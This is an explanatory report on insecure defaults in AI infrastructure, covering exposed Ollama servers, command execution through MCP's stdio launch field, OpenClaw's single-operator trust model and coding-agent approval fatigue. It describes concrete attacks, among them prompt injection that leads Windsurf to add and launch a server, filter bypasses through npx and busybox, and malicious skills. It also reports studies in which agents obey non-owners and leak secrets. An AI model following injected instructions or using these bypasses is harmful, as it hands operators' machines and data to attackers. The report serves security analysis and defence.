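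Users have been asking Ollama for a password since October 2023. According to LeakIX's history of the requests, a contributor submitted working code in 2024, but Ollama's founder turned it down and suggested a proxy instead, a separate program that checks visitors before passing on their requests. The founder argued that operators need many different kinds of login and that Ollama should stay focused on serving models. That division of labour is reasonable, and LeakIX agrees that a proxy works, but Ollama's documentation leaves out a step. As Cornelißen notes, the sample proxy configuration in the FAQ only forwards requests, so readers have to add the login themselves. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company Mysterium VPN found a login on only 2 per cent of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Very few operators who stay on the public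 internet therefore require a login, though the scan can't show how many people heed the documentation, because it would miss those who followed the advice by moving to a private network.

Redis's maker worried more about breaking installations that worked. Saltzer and Schroeder partly answer this worry: people notice when a system refuses access and can fix it, but they don't notice when it is open to everyone. A refusal can still cut a working website off from its database, so it was reasonable of Redis to confine protected mode to new versions. But the users who had been exposed longest then kept the old behaviour until they upgraded, and many people upgrade slowly. In February 2026 LeakIX found roughly 1,000 Ollama servers still vulnerable to "Probllama", a flaw catalogued in 2024 that lets an intruder take over the system, although a newer version had long since fixed it. LeakIX adds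 that if a server has no password, anyone who can connect to it will be able to exploit every future flaw of this sort.

Safeguards can also create false confidence. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that features which prevent mistakes do not make a system secure against a determined attacker, and protected mode is largely a feature of that kind. Antirez described an attack that gets past it, in which a web page makes the browser send Redis commands from the same machine. He had to block that separately, by making Redis close the connection as soon as it recognises a web request. Passwords can mislead too. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests on to AI companies, and the security firm Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways accepted "sk-1234", the example administrator's key, as reported in The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin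 Key* (2026). An example key that people copy is in effect a default, which is a reason for software to generate a random key at installation, but hardly a reason to have no key. A warning in a manual can also mislead the software's maker, who may consider the problem solved.

Redis and Ollama differ in how many of their exposed operators wanted to be reachable. Most of the Redis operators apparently didn't need outside connections, so refusing them by default did little harm. Many Ollama operators do need them, and the default makes them choose between a server that refuses outside connections and one that anyone can use. A better default for them would let Ollama listen on the network only once a password is set, which is roughly what Ray plans for its clusters. LeakIX estimates that this would take one new setting and about twenty lines of code. That estimate leaves out the programs that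 connect to Ollama, each of which would have to be changed to send the password, a difficulty antirez had also expected with Redis. But the change would affect only operators who open their servers to a network, not people who run Ollama on their own laptops.

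## The Model Context Protocol: a local launch command used in hosted services

Ray, Redis and Ollama are safe only if strangers cannot connect to them, whereas the safety of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) depends on the owner of a computer deciding which programs it starts. MCP is a standard for connecting language models to tools. A programmer writes one connector for a database, and any AI application that supports MCP can then use it. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, after OpenAI had adopted it, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Attack frameworks such as CyberStrikeAI also use MCP.

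### Starting a server from a configuration file

In MCP's terms, the connector is a server and the AI application is its client, although both often run on the same computer. The Agentic AI Foundation says MCP was originally designed for a single application, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop, talking to a local server over stdio. Stdio, short for standard input and output, is the basic channel that programs on one machine use to pass text to each other.

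The client has to start a local server, so the user's configuration file contains a command and its arguments, such as `python` and `myapp.py`. The client has the operating system run that command, sends the new program a first message and waits for an answer in MCP's format. If a valid answer comes back, the model can use the server's tools; otherwise, the client reports an error.

The client can find out whether a program is an MCP server only by running it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that if the command deletes files instead of starting a server, the files are gone by the time the error appears. This gives no new power to someone who wrote the configuration file on their own laptop, since they could have typed the same command into a terminal.

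Now suppose a company runs a website where customers build agents, and the site has a form for adding MCP servers. A customer enters the command, but the client runs it on the company's machine with the website's privileges, which may include access to passwords, databases and other customers' conversations. MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients, receive the same two pieces of text in both cases, so they can't distinguish a command typed by the machine's owner from one typed by a stranger.

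### What OX Security's researchers did

OX Security, which sells software for finding flaws in code, began its research in November 2025 and published the results on 15 April 2026. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* traces the discovery to GPT Researcher, a web research program that let developers configure their own stdio server. OX later made more than 30 disclosures to makers and maintainers. It reports more than 200 affected open-source projects in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*.

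The same post reports ten CVEs, but its table contains only nine different numbers, because the products Bisheng and Jaaz share one. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, which the company has since updated, gives Jaaz its own number and lists twelve CVEs. It describes 17 vulnerable products, five without a CVE number.

In the simplest cases, the product's web page had a field for the launch command. LangFlow, IBM's program for building AI workflows, gave a session token to anyone who asked for one, which a stranger could use to add a server and run a command. OX used Shodan to find 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet, although it was designed for local use. Their operators had moved it out of its intended setting, as Ray's had. GPT Researcher could be attacked even on a private laptop, because a malicious web page open in the browser could make the program run a command, much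 as in the browser attack on Ray.

Letta, a hosted platform for agents with long-term memory, offered only connections to remote servers in its web form. The researchers read the source code and found that Letta's servers still accepted the stdio type. They filled in the form, intercepted the outgoing request, changed the connection type to stdio and added a command, which ran on Letta's production servers. This worked because the restriction existed only in the web page, and users can change anything their browser sends.

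Flowise's programmers knew of the risk and had tried harder to prevent it, allowing only a few commands and stripping special characters from the input. One permitted command was `npx`, which downloads and runs packages of JavaScript code. Its `-c` option runs any other command, and the researchers used it to get past the filter in one step. The filter checked the program's name but not whether its options could run other commands. The same method worked on another framework, Upsonic.

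Attackers could also reach the launch command through prompt injection. Windsurf is a programming tool whose AI agent can edit the file that lists its MCP servers. OX set up a web page that served hidden instructions to Windsurf, and the agent added a new server to the file. Windsurf then ran the new server's launch command without asking the user. Cursor, Claude Code and similar tools required at least one approval first, which is why their makers did not accept the finding as a vulnerability. That approval protects users only if they can tell from the screen that accepting an edit to a settings file will start a program.

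OX ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, including Letta. These results are the strongest part of the research because they show that professional companies, not only hobbyists with a misplaced server, had let customers supply the launch command. However, these were the researchers' own tests, whereas in Ray's case Oligo had found commands left by intruders.

The company also submitted a harmless test package to 11 marketplaces, the online directories where developers find MCP servers, and nine published it. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that, of the other two, GitHub rejected the package and Cline did not respond. This tested a separate weakness. Keeping strangers out of the configuration would not protect a developer who installs a malicious server from a directory, because that developer has chosen the launch command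 personally and is mistaken about what it does.

### Seven thousand servers observed, 200,000 estimated

The two large numbers in OX's headline don't measure what OX observed. The 150 million counts downloads. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report and promotes its author's own security product, gives 73 million downloads for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. These total 152 million, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. FastMCP and LiteLLM depend on the SDK, so one installation can count twice, and automated systems often download a library again each time they rebuild a program.

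OX's post reports "7,000+" publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total". According to flyingpenguin, the exact count of accessible servers was 7,374, found through Shodan. VentureBeat says OX extrapolated the larger figure from the smaller one but gives no ratio, and OX's post doesn't explain the method. The larger figure is about 27 times the smaller, so OX must have assumed about 26 unseen installations for every one it found.

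There may well be that many. Most installations are probably on laptops and company networks that Shodan can't reach, but strangers on the internet usually can't reach them either, for the same reason. So the estimate is better read as a guess at how many copies contain the behaviour than as a count of systems open to attack. Penligent's *MCP STDIO RCE, The Agent Execution Boundary Failed* makes this distinction, while OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, a summary for managers, reports the estimate as "200K+ exposed servers".

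Even the 7,374 figure should be read with some care. An internet scan can detect the web page of a product, such as LangFlow, that is known to pass commands to stdio. It can't detect the stdio connection itself, which runs between two programs on one machine and has no network address. Whether a stranger could run a command on a particular server would still depend on its version and on whether the operator had put a login or a firewall in front of it.

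### Anthropic's position

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to OX's report, as quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and added that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". Anthropic had published no statement of its own when VentureBeat's article appeared, and the article treats "expected" as the only word the company had put on record. OX also summarises Anthropic as saying that developers must sanitise their input, meaning check it and remove anything dangerous.

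The project's documentation supports most of this position. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the client starts the server as a local program, and both may have the same privileges. The SDK protects neither from the other, since a malicious server can run any code once someone has started it. The policy states that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", and anyone who wants the server to have fewer privileges must arrange the isolation. The policy still covers flaws that an attacker can reach over MCP's remote connections.

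This is a clear and reasonable account of the trust boundary on a laptop, but it covers only attacks between a client and a server. In OX's main cases, the attacker was a third party who supplied the command that a legitimate client ran. The boundary that failed was between a web service and its customers, and only the web service's programmers could see it.

Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic revised the security policy to recommend caution with stdio adapters. VentureBeat quotes the OX researchers as saying that the change "didn't fix anything". In the same article, Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, called it a meaningful step but also said that "Guidance is not an architectural control." Anyscale had also relied on guidance in its dispute over Ray, but Ray's documentation is written for the people who run Ray, while a warning about stdio has to reach the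 programmer of every product that includes an MCP client. The operators of those products may never learn that the client is there.

LangChain and FastMCP, two libraries that make MCP simpler to use, pass the launch command on unchanged. LangChain told OX that the application's author must validate untrusted input, while FastMCP said that the MCP specification called for starting a program. Some companies replied that their customers' commands ran inside a sandbox. OX accepts that this protects other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still mine cryptocurrency there or use the machine to hide the source of other attacks.

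### Four proposals and the case against filtering

OX proposed four changes, as flyingpenguin lists them:

1. Applications would start only servers that a fixed file, the manifest, already describes.
2. The SDKs would block high-risk commands by default.
3. A programmer who wants to build launch commands from changing input would have to switch on a "dangerous mode".
4. Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

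VentureBeat sets out the best case against such restrictions. Stdio is meant to start whatever local program the user wants, so a strict filter would break it for legitimate servers. A loose filter would only move the problem into the programs it let through. A universal standard also has to support tools its designers never thought of.

This is a strong argument against the second proposal, and OX's own work on Flowise supports it. CSO Online's *RCE by design* reports that OX wants the SDKs to block programs such as `bash`, `curl` and `rm`. But `npx` can run any of them, and so can `python`, the command in OX's example of proper use. To stop an attacker, the SDKs would have to block `npx` and `python` too, which would prevent most MCP servers from starting.

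The argument is much weaker against the manifest and the dangerous mode, because neither depends on judging whether a command is safe. With a manifest, the owner of the machine writes the commands in advance and a customer can only choose among them by name. That restores the original assumption, provided the website doesn't let customers add entries to the manifest. With a dangerous mode, commands that can change wouldn't run until the programmer added a setting such as `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that MCP could be redesigned this way and still be as useful.

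Such a setting would be an enforced default like the one Redis adopted, with similar drawbacks. Existing programs would stop working until someone changed them. The SDK also can't tell a fixed command from one supplied by a customer, since both arrive as text, so in practice the setting would have to apply to every command outside a manifest. Programmers might then copy the setting between projects without thinking. Still, it would appear in the code where the mistake happens, and a reviewer or scanner could search for it, whereas the protocol's current warning is in a document that the programmer may never open.

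In *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, Ben Hirschberg (2026), technology chief of the security company ARMO, argues that MCP should not be singled out, since developers' tools have run commands from configuration files for years. Jupyter, which scientists use to write and run code, starts programs from a file much like MCP's. The package manager npm runs a command from a package's description when someone installs the package, and a worm used this feature in 2025 to spread through more than 795 packages. Hirschberg accepts that the individual products had real bugs, but he attributes them to untrusted input crossing a trust boundary to reach the command, not to the existence of a command field.

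Hirschberg would rather compare how well each tool checks with its user before it runs something. He ranks MCP in the middle because applications such as Claude Desktop ask for approval of each server and need a restart. He ranks direnv highest. It loads settings for a project, records a fingerprint of the approved file, and asks again after any edit. That would help prevent the Windsurf attack, in which an agent changed the file without the user's knowledge. It would not protect Letta, because the attacker would have been the person approving the command. Hirschberg's comparison covers files on a developer's own machine, but MCP's assumption failed most plainly in hosted services.

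### Who patched

Because the protocol did not change, each integrator had to decide how to respond. The responses below come from OX's publications and from VentureBeat's review, which was current as of 1 May 2026.

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| DocsGPT, Bisheng, Flowise | Fixes released |
| Letta | Fixed on the hosted platform; OX still lists all downloadable versions as vulnerable |
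| Upsonic | Added a warning from version 0.72.0 |
| LangFlow | Partly fixed according to VentureBeat; OX lists all versions as vulnerable |
| Windsurf, Langchain-Chatchat | No confirmed fix |
| GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Jaaz | OX reported the flaw and lists no fix |

Some entries in the table are uncertain because OX's two pages sometimes disagree. For example, its main post marks Bisheng as patched, while the advisory lists all versions as affected. Slow communication added to the delay. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January and got its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March. VentureBeat also points out that a patch fixes only one product. A programmer who builds a new web service on the SDK still starts with the old behaviour and can make the same mistake.

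The protocol's maintainers have since published a large revision, dated 28 July 2026. The first change listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes sessions from the remote connection, so that any of several machines can answer a request. The Model Context Protocol blog also highlights stronger authorisation and a framework for extensions. These changes mainly help companies that run MCP servers over a network, as much of the industry now does, although the protocol began on the desktop. None of them limits the command that a local client may run. The project's security group does list the isolation of stdio programs among the topics it shares with the group responsible for connections, so the maintainers have not dropped the subject.

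### Example servers and the code people copy

The project's reference servers are small working servers that demonstrate the protocol's features. Their Model Context Protocol security notice describes them as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions". Anthropic pays researchers for flaws they find in the SDKs it maintains, but not for flaws in the examples. That is a sensible use of a limited budget if people only read the examples to learn from them.

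But a reference server is also working software. A developer can connect one to a real database in minutes, and the client will treat it like any other server. Someone who copies its code into a new product also copies any flaws, but the notice remains in the original repository. Starter kits spread mistakes in the same way. OX's advisory lists a flaw in create-mcp-server-stdio, a template for new servers, among the related flaws that other researchers had reported.

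Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* analysed more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code and estimated that between 600 and 1,650 of them, or 3.1 to 8.6 per cent, have an exploitable vulnerability. Of the vulnerable repositories classified by hand, 42.6 per cent showed signs of AI-generated code. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these flaws came from copied examples. Bustan suspects that coding assistants worsen the problem because they reproduce familiar patterns without checking them, and developers who rely on the assistants won't check them either.

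## OpenClaw: a personal assistant shared with other people

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that acts on its owner's computer and takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It is safe only if everyone who can give it orders is someone the owner would trust with the computer itself. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw by the end of that week (Censys, *OpenClaw in the Wild*). By May it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) ranks it sixth among all projects there.

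### How a chat message becomes a command

OpenClaw's central part is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine and connects to the chat apps. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), when a message arrives, the gateway collects the chat history, the installed skills (add-ons that explain how to do a task) and the list of permitted tools, and passes them to a language model. The model replies with text or with a tool call, such as a shell command. OpenClaw runs the command, adds its output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model has finished, and the gateway then sends the answer back to the chat. If the owner texts a request for a spreadsheet of next week's weather, OpenClaw saves the file on their computer at home.

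The agent can also act when nobody has written to it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway by default prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. The paper adds that an agent on a personal machine can access all the files, passwords and services there unless its owner restricts it.

### One trust boundary per gateway

OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation describes a "personal assistant" model with one trusted operator boundary per gateway. Anyone who can log in to the gateway counts as a trusted operator, so its users don't have separate rights. An organisation whose users might attack one another should give each user a separate gateway with its own passwords, ideally on a separate machine.

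Each conversation has a session key, a label that OpenClaw uses to find the right chat history. The documentation calls these keys "routing selectors, not authorization tokens", meaning that they determine where a message goes but don't show what its sender is allowed to do. The agent also runs commands on the machine without asking for approval, which the documentation describes as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator.

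Under the heading "Not vulnerabilities by design", it lists reports that the maintainers usually close without action. They include:

- prompt injection that doesn't also get past a login, a policy or a sandbox
- claims that assume hostile users on one shared machine
- complaints that an operator can read other people's chat history on a shared gateway
- complaints about missing permissions for individual users that treat the session key as a login

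The list follows from the model, much as Anyscale's position on Ray followed from assuming a private network. But an operator can test from outside whether a network is closed, and has no such test for trust among colleagues.

### An agent in a workplace channel

Suppose Maria runs OpenClaw on her office computer and adds it to her firm's Slack channel so nine colleagues can ask it about delivery dates. The computer also holds a file of supplier passwords, and she has connected OpenClaw to her mailbox.

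One colleague, Tom, asks the agent to show him the password file. The gateway finds Tom on its list of permitted senders and uses the session key to fetch his conversation. The model then requests a command that reads the file. OpenClaw runs the command under Maria's account, so the operating system treats this as Maria opening her own file. The model might refuse, but nothing else in the default configuration would stop the command. Tom could also have the agent delete files or send email in Maria's name.

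Maria could give each colleague a separate session. This is worth doing because the default mode puts all conversations into one shared context, as *From Laptop to Organization*, a United Nations University guide, warns. But a session only determines which history the model receives. Commands still run under the same account, with access to the same files. OpenClaw stores the transcripts as ordinary files in Maria's home folder, so Tom can ask the agent to read a colleague's conversation.

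Even if Tom is honest, he could paste in a customer's message that contains hidden instructions, and the customer may then be able to use the same tools. Limiting who can give orders wouldn't entirely prevent this, because by default the model also receives quoted messages and earlier posts from people who aren't allowed to give them. Maria's safest choice would be to run a second gateway on a machine that holds only the delivery schedule.

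### From one operator to a trusting team

By September 2026, OpenClaw's supported setting had widened. The project had described version 1 as "designed for a single operator", according to eesel AI's *OpenClaw 2.0*. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, introduced shared cloud sessions, in which several people work with the same agent, and OpenClaw's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* invited users to go "multiplayer with your family or team". OpenClaw's *Security trust model* accepts "a single operator or a mutually trusting team" on one gateway.

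The policy changed less than these phrases suggest. The May documentation had already allowed one company team to share an agent, provided that the agent did only company work and ran on a dedicated machine with no personal accounts. This exception later became part of the definition.

Still, the new condition is harder to verify. Software can detect that a second person is sending messages, but not whether two people trust each other. Trust can also lapse when a contractor joins the channel or an employee is about to leave. The team also needs a great deal of trust, because by default any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can search and read every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. The September out-of-scope list includes this access too. To count as "mutually trusting," Maria's firm would have to let Tom read whatever his colleagues have asked the assistant.

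OpenClaw now has named roles that limit what each teammate's connection can do, but the documentation describes them as guardrails for collaboration, not isolation between users. Later that month, the project reported that an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits had confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical, and that it had fixed all those requiring action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). OpenClaw had sometimes failed to carry permissions through multi-step requests, and one lesson was that revoking someone's access must also stop tasks already running. This matters more for a team, which has to revoke access whenever a member leaves, than for a lone operator, who rarely needs to.

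### Which controls are on by default

OpenClaw enforces part of its trust model. The table describes a regular installation, based on that model and on OpenClaw's *Security* page as of November 2026. The sandbox entry comes from Pirch and colleagues.

| Control | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Local address | The gateway accepts connections only from its own machine | On, except in container images |
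| Pairing | An unknown person who writes to the agent gets a code, and the agent ignores the message | On for most chat apps |
| Group allowlist | Only approved groups or senders can start the agent, usually by mentioning it | On, though a few workplace channels trust every member |
| Command approval | The operator confirms commands before they run | Off |
| Sandbox | Tools run in a container with limited access to the machine | Off |
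| Security audit | A command that reports risky settings and can repair a few | Runs when the operator starts it |

OpenClaw's access controls are on, but the controls that would limit people who already have access are off. This suits a single owner who wants to keep strangers out and not be interrupted, but all nine colleagues in Maria's channel already have access.

Even with a single owner, the local address did not fully protect the gateway. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that before version 2026.1.29, a malicious web page could steal the gateway's login token through the owner's browser and then run commands. Web pages had reached Ray and GPT Researcher from inside the machine in much the same way.

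The audit looks for dangerous combinations, such as powerful tools combined with a chat channel open to anyone. Its repair option changes open groups to allowlists and tightens file permissions, but leaves most decisions to the operator. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a user's test of version 2026.9.3 in which the audit flagged the disabled sandbox as critical because the agent used a small model and had web access. In the same test, the agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder. The operator could still use the agent without fixing the problem the audit had found.

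### Exposed gateways and company use

Censys counted 21,639 gateways on the public internet on 31 January 2026 by searching for web pages with the title of OpenClaw's control panel. Less than a week earlier, the count was about 1,000. Most of the gateways still required a token before a visitor could do anything, so they were reachable from outside their intended network but not open as the exposed Ray clusters were.

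Other firms soon published larger numbers. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that the security company Bitsight observed more than 30,000 gateways between 27 January and 8 February. Another company, SecurityScorecard, published its findings on 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). It counted 40,214 gateways at 28,663 internet addresses and considered 63 per cent of the deployments it observed vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

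SecurityScorecard's running total of exposed gateways soon passed 135,000, and Penligent repeats a claim that it later exceeded 220,000. Censys, which identified the program by technical details of its web responses, found only 63,070 on 31 March. longform.social, which compares the counts, notes that closing one port could remove an operator from the Censys figure, even if other ports on the same machine stayed open. The safest conclusion is that tens of thousands of operators had made a local assistant reachable by strangers by the end of March. None of these totals measures how many gateways intruders took over.

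Companies began using OpenClaw early, sometimes without knowing it. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* cites a report that one in five organisations had it without their IT department's approval. An attack on the coding agent Cline also installed it on some developers' machines without their consent. In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger writes that companies now run it in production, and that Atlassian and other business partners have helped with access controls and password handling.

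### Malicious skills

Even when only its owner can reach a gateway, it may still receive someone else's instructions through a skill. Skills come from sources that include ClawHub, a public directory, and OpenClaw puts their text into the model's context with the same standing as the owner's instructions. According to the documentation, operators should treat skill folders as trusted code.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines a skill that supposedly supplied stock prices. Its text stated that the service required an extra program, and the skill's only function was to get the owner to install it. The agent would pass the instructions on to its owner, with a download link for Windows or, for a Mac, a page with a command to paste into the terminal. That command fetched and ran the attacker's script. OpenClaw's controls on the agent's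 commands did not apply because the owner ran the command personally.

There have been other cases. A SANS Internet Storm Center listing from February includes a report by the security firm Koi on 341 malicious skills. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more in June, including two that installed password-stealing programs on Macs. Steinberger writes that the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation cases in one month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged, which suggests that stricter filtering would block more legitimate skills.

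### What 470 advisories had in common

Suwansathit and colleagues also examined whether OpenClaw's own controls worked. They studied 470 security advisories (notices of flaws and their fixes) dated from 31 January to 15 April 2026. They sorted the flaws by the part of the program affected and the stage of an attack at which an intruder could use them, and compared the code before and after selected fixes. Just over half of the advisories concerned the gateway (121) or the connections to chat apps (119). Another 77 concerned the rules for which commands the agent may run.

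Thirteen of the chat advisories described ways around the allowlist, which is supposed to keep strangers from giving the agent orders. Nextcloud Talk, one of the supported apps, gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name that the user can change. OpenClaw accepted either on the allowlist. If an owner allowed "alice", anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could command the agent. Telegram usernames caused a similar problem, and OpenClaw's automated tests had checked that matching by username worked. The programmers fixed the flaw by removing username matching and reversing the test to check that usernames were rejected.

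The command approval system had similar gaps. It identified a command by its text, which doesn't always show what will run. For example, busybox is one program that contains many others, including a shell. Once an owner had permanently approved one shell command that ran through busybox, the agent could run any other shell command the same way. The sandbox relied on the container software's safe settings, and OpenClaw didn't check whether someone had overridden them. Adding that check took 691 lines of code.

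Suwansathit and colleagues trace these flaws to the lack of a common trust policy. Programmers wrote the connections to 15 chat platforms separately, and several relied on the readable name instead of the permanent identifier. OpenClaw's narrow scope does not excuse the flaws, because they also endangered owners who shared the agent with nobody.

The number of advisories is a poorer guide to the danger because it partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. Steinberger counts 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which the maintainers published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. The 470 advisories were presumably among those published, which would mean the maintainers accepted them as real flaws.

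### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested what an attacker can do after gaining access. They compared OpenClaw with three similar agents: IronClaw, whose makers put security first; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small code base; and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox. They reset a virtual machine before each test, attacked the agent through a chat message or a malicious skill, and recorded its actions with a monitor in the operating system. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

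| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was another person with permission to message the agent. In one test, which closely resembled Tom's request, a user told the agent a secret and a second user asked for it. All four agents revealed the secret. They also sent messages to outsiders when an attacker asked them to.

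The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenClaw because the researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, as its instructions recommend, but left OpenClaw's off because that is the default. With its sandbox on, Nanobot blocked all five attacks on the agent's files and settings and on passwords stored on the machine. The researchers argue that an ordinary user would run the default, and OpenClaw's result is a fair measure of that setup.

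The results also depended on the model. The main tests used Qwen 3.5, which anyone can download. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only five of the attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. The researchers didn't spend money on adapting their prompts to GPT-5.5, though, so a determined attacker might do better. Reading another user's secret through OpenClaw worked with all four models they tried.

Most of these attacks fall under OpenClaw's out-of-scope list, since they came from people sharing a gateway. But Pirch and colleagues also found "blatant gaps" between the documented security plans and the code. Their example is the built-in audit, which looks for `eval`, a function that runs text as a program. The audit recognised `eval` only when the parentheses were on the same line as its name, so a line break hid it. The audit could therefore falsely reassure an owner who follows the documentation exactly.

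### The dispute over the narrow scope

Steinberger defends the scope mainly as a way to handle the large number of reports. By his count, the maintainers rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Some of those rejected only described the agent running commands, which it is designed to do. Volunteers can cite a written trust model when they close such reports. He adds that most of the hardening addressed threats from multiple users, which most people never face, and that some of it removed features ordinary users had. Another argument for the scope is technical. OpenClaw can't truthfully promise to protect users from each other while one account runs everybody's commands, but separate gateways under separate accounts can rely on the operating system to keep them apart.

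Steinberger is most critical of *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.), in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate six OpenClaw agents, mostly over Discord and email. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and one disabled its own email program while trying to protect a secret. *ClawSafety* (2026) concludes from the study that agents have no reliable way to distinguish an owner's instructions from anyone else's. Steinberger objects that the researchers disabled the guardrails, gave the agents administrator rights and no sandbox, and presented the result as what users get. *Agents of Chaos* does report that some agents had administrator rights, which goes beyond a normal installation. On the other points his objection is weaker, because OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off and runs commands without approval by default.

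The critics put more weight on who was likely to install such a program. Trend Micro accepts that prompt injection and data theft threaten every agent, but considers OpenClaw unsuitable for casual use because its users can grant it any permission without an enforced check. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, by comparison, blocks bank transfers and asks the user before sending an email. Trend Micro attributes the alarm about OpenClaw to its users' freedom to grant permissions, combined with its sudden popularity. Pirch and colleagues add that security shouldn't depend on expertise the average user can't be expected to have.

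Shared use in particular was easy to foresee. OpenClaw connects to Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams, which exist for group conversation, and its documentation in May had a section on the "real risk" of a shared Slack workspace. The maker had therefore anticipated the danger, but whether describing it was enough is still disputed.

OpenClaw's audit already raises the severity of some findings when it detects signs that people with different levels of trust share a gateway. OpenClaw could also turn on the sandbox when it detects these signs, and let the operator turn it off. This would be less convenient for families and small teams, many of whom want the agent to reach the owner's files. It would probably have protected Maria's password file, but not her colleagues' conversations. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, and it still revealed one user's secret to another.

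## Coding agents moved from a supervised terminal to automated pipelines

OpenClaw runs commands without asking unless its owner changes the settings. Most coding agents, which write and test software on a developer's computer, began with the opposite default. Claude Code and the Cursor editor asked before running a command, so their safety depended on someone reading the request. Many developers have since stopped reading the requests closely or turned them off, and companies now run the same agents in automated systems where there is nobody to ask.

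### What a permission prompt protects

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test in her company's project. The agent reads the code, proposes a change and asks to run the test, and she recognises the command and approves it. If the agent then asks to upload a folder to an unfamiliar address, she can see that fixing the test doesn't require this, and she refuses. Her refusal stops the upload whether the model made a mistake or followed instructions hidden in a file, because the command doesn't run until she agrees.

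Prompts give limited protection even when she pays attention. A prompt shows the text of a command, not everything the command will do. Running the tests, for example, starts whatever programs the project's files specify, which is safe if her colleagues wrote them but may not be if a stranger did. Some actions produce no prompt. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes an agent that can read files and edit most of the project without approval, but by default needs approval for terminal commands. In 2025 Cursor advised users to review every command before the agent ran it. Prompts therefore depend on the developer trusting the code, knowing the task and reading each request.

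### Approval fatigue

Users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that they accepted 93 per cent of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent in August. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, so they do object when they have a whole proposal to judge. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

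Anthropic also tested attention directly in a coding study, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

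The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so an engineer responsible for a live database might do better. Anthropic was also about to replace the prompts, which gave it a reason to show them at their worst. Neither point easily explains the decline over a session, though, because the stakes were as low at the start as at the end.

### The same agent in a build pipeline

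A build pipeline is a set of automatic jobs that test, package and publish software. GitHub calls these jobs workflows, and a workflow can start whenever someone opens an issue, which is a bug report or a request. Projects with more issues than their maintainers could read began using agents to sort and label them and draft replies.

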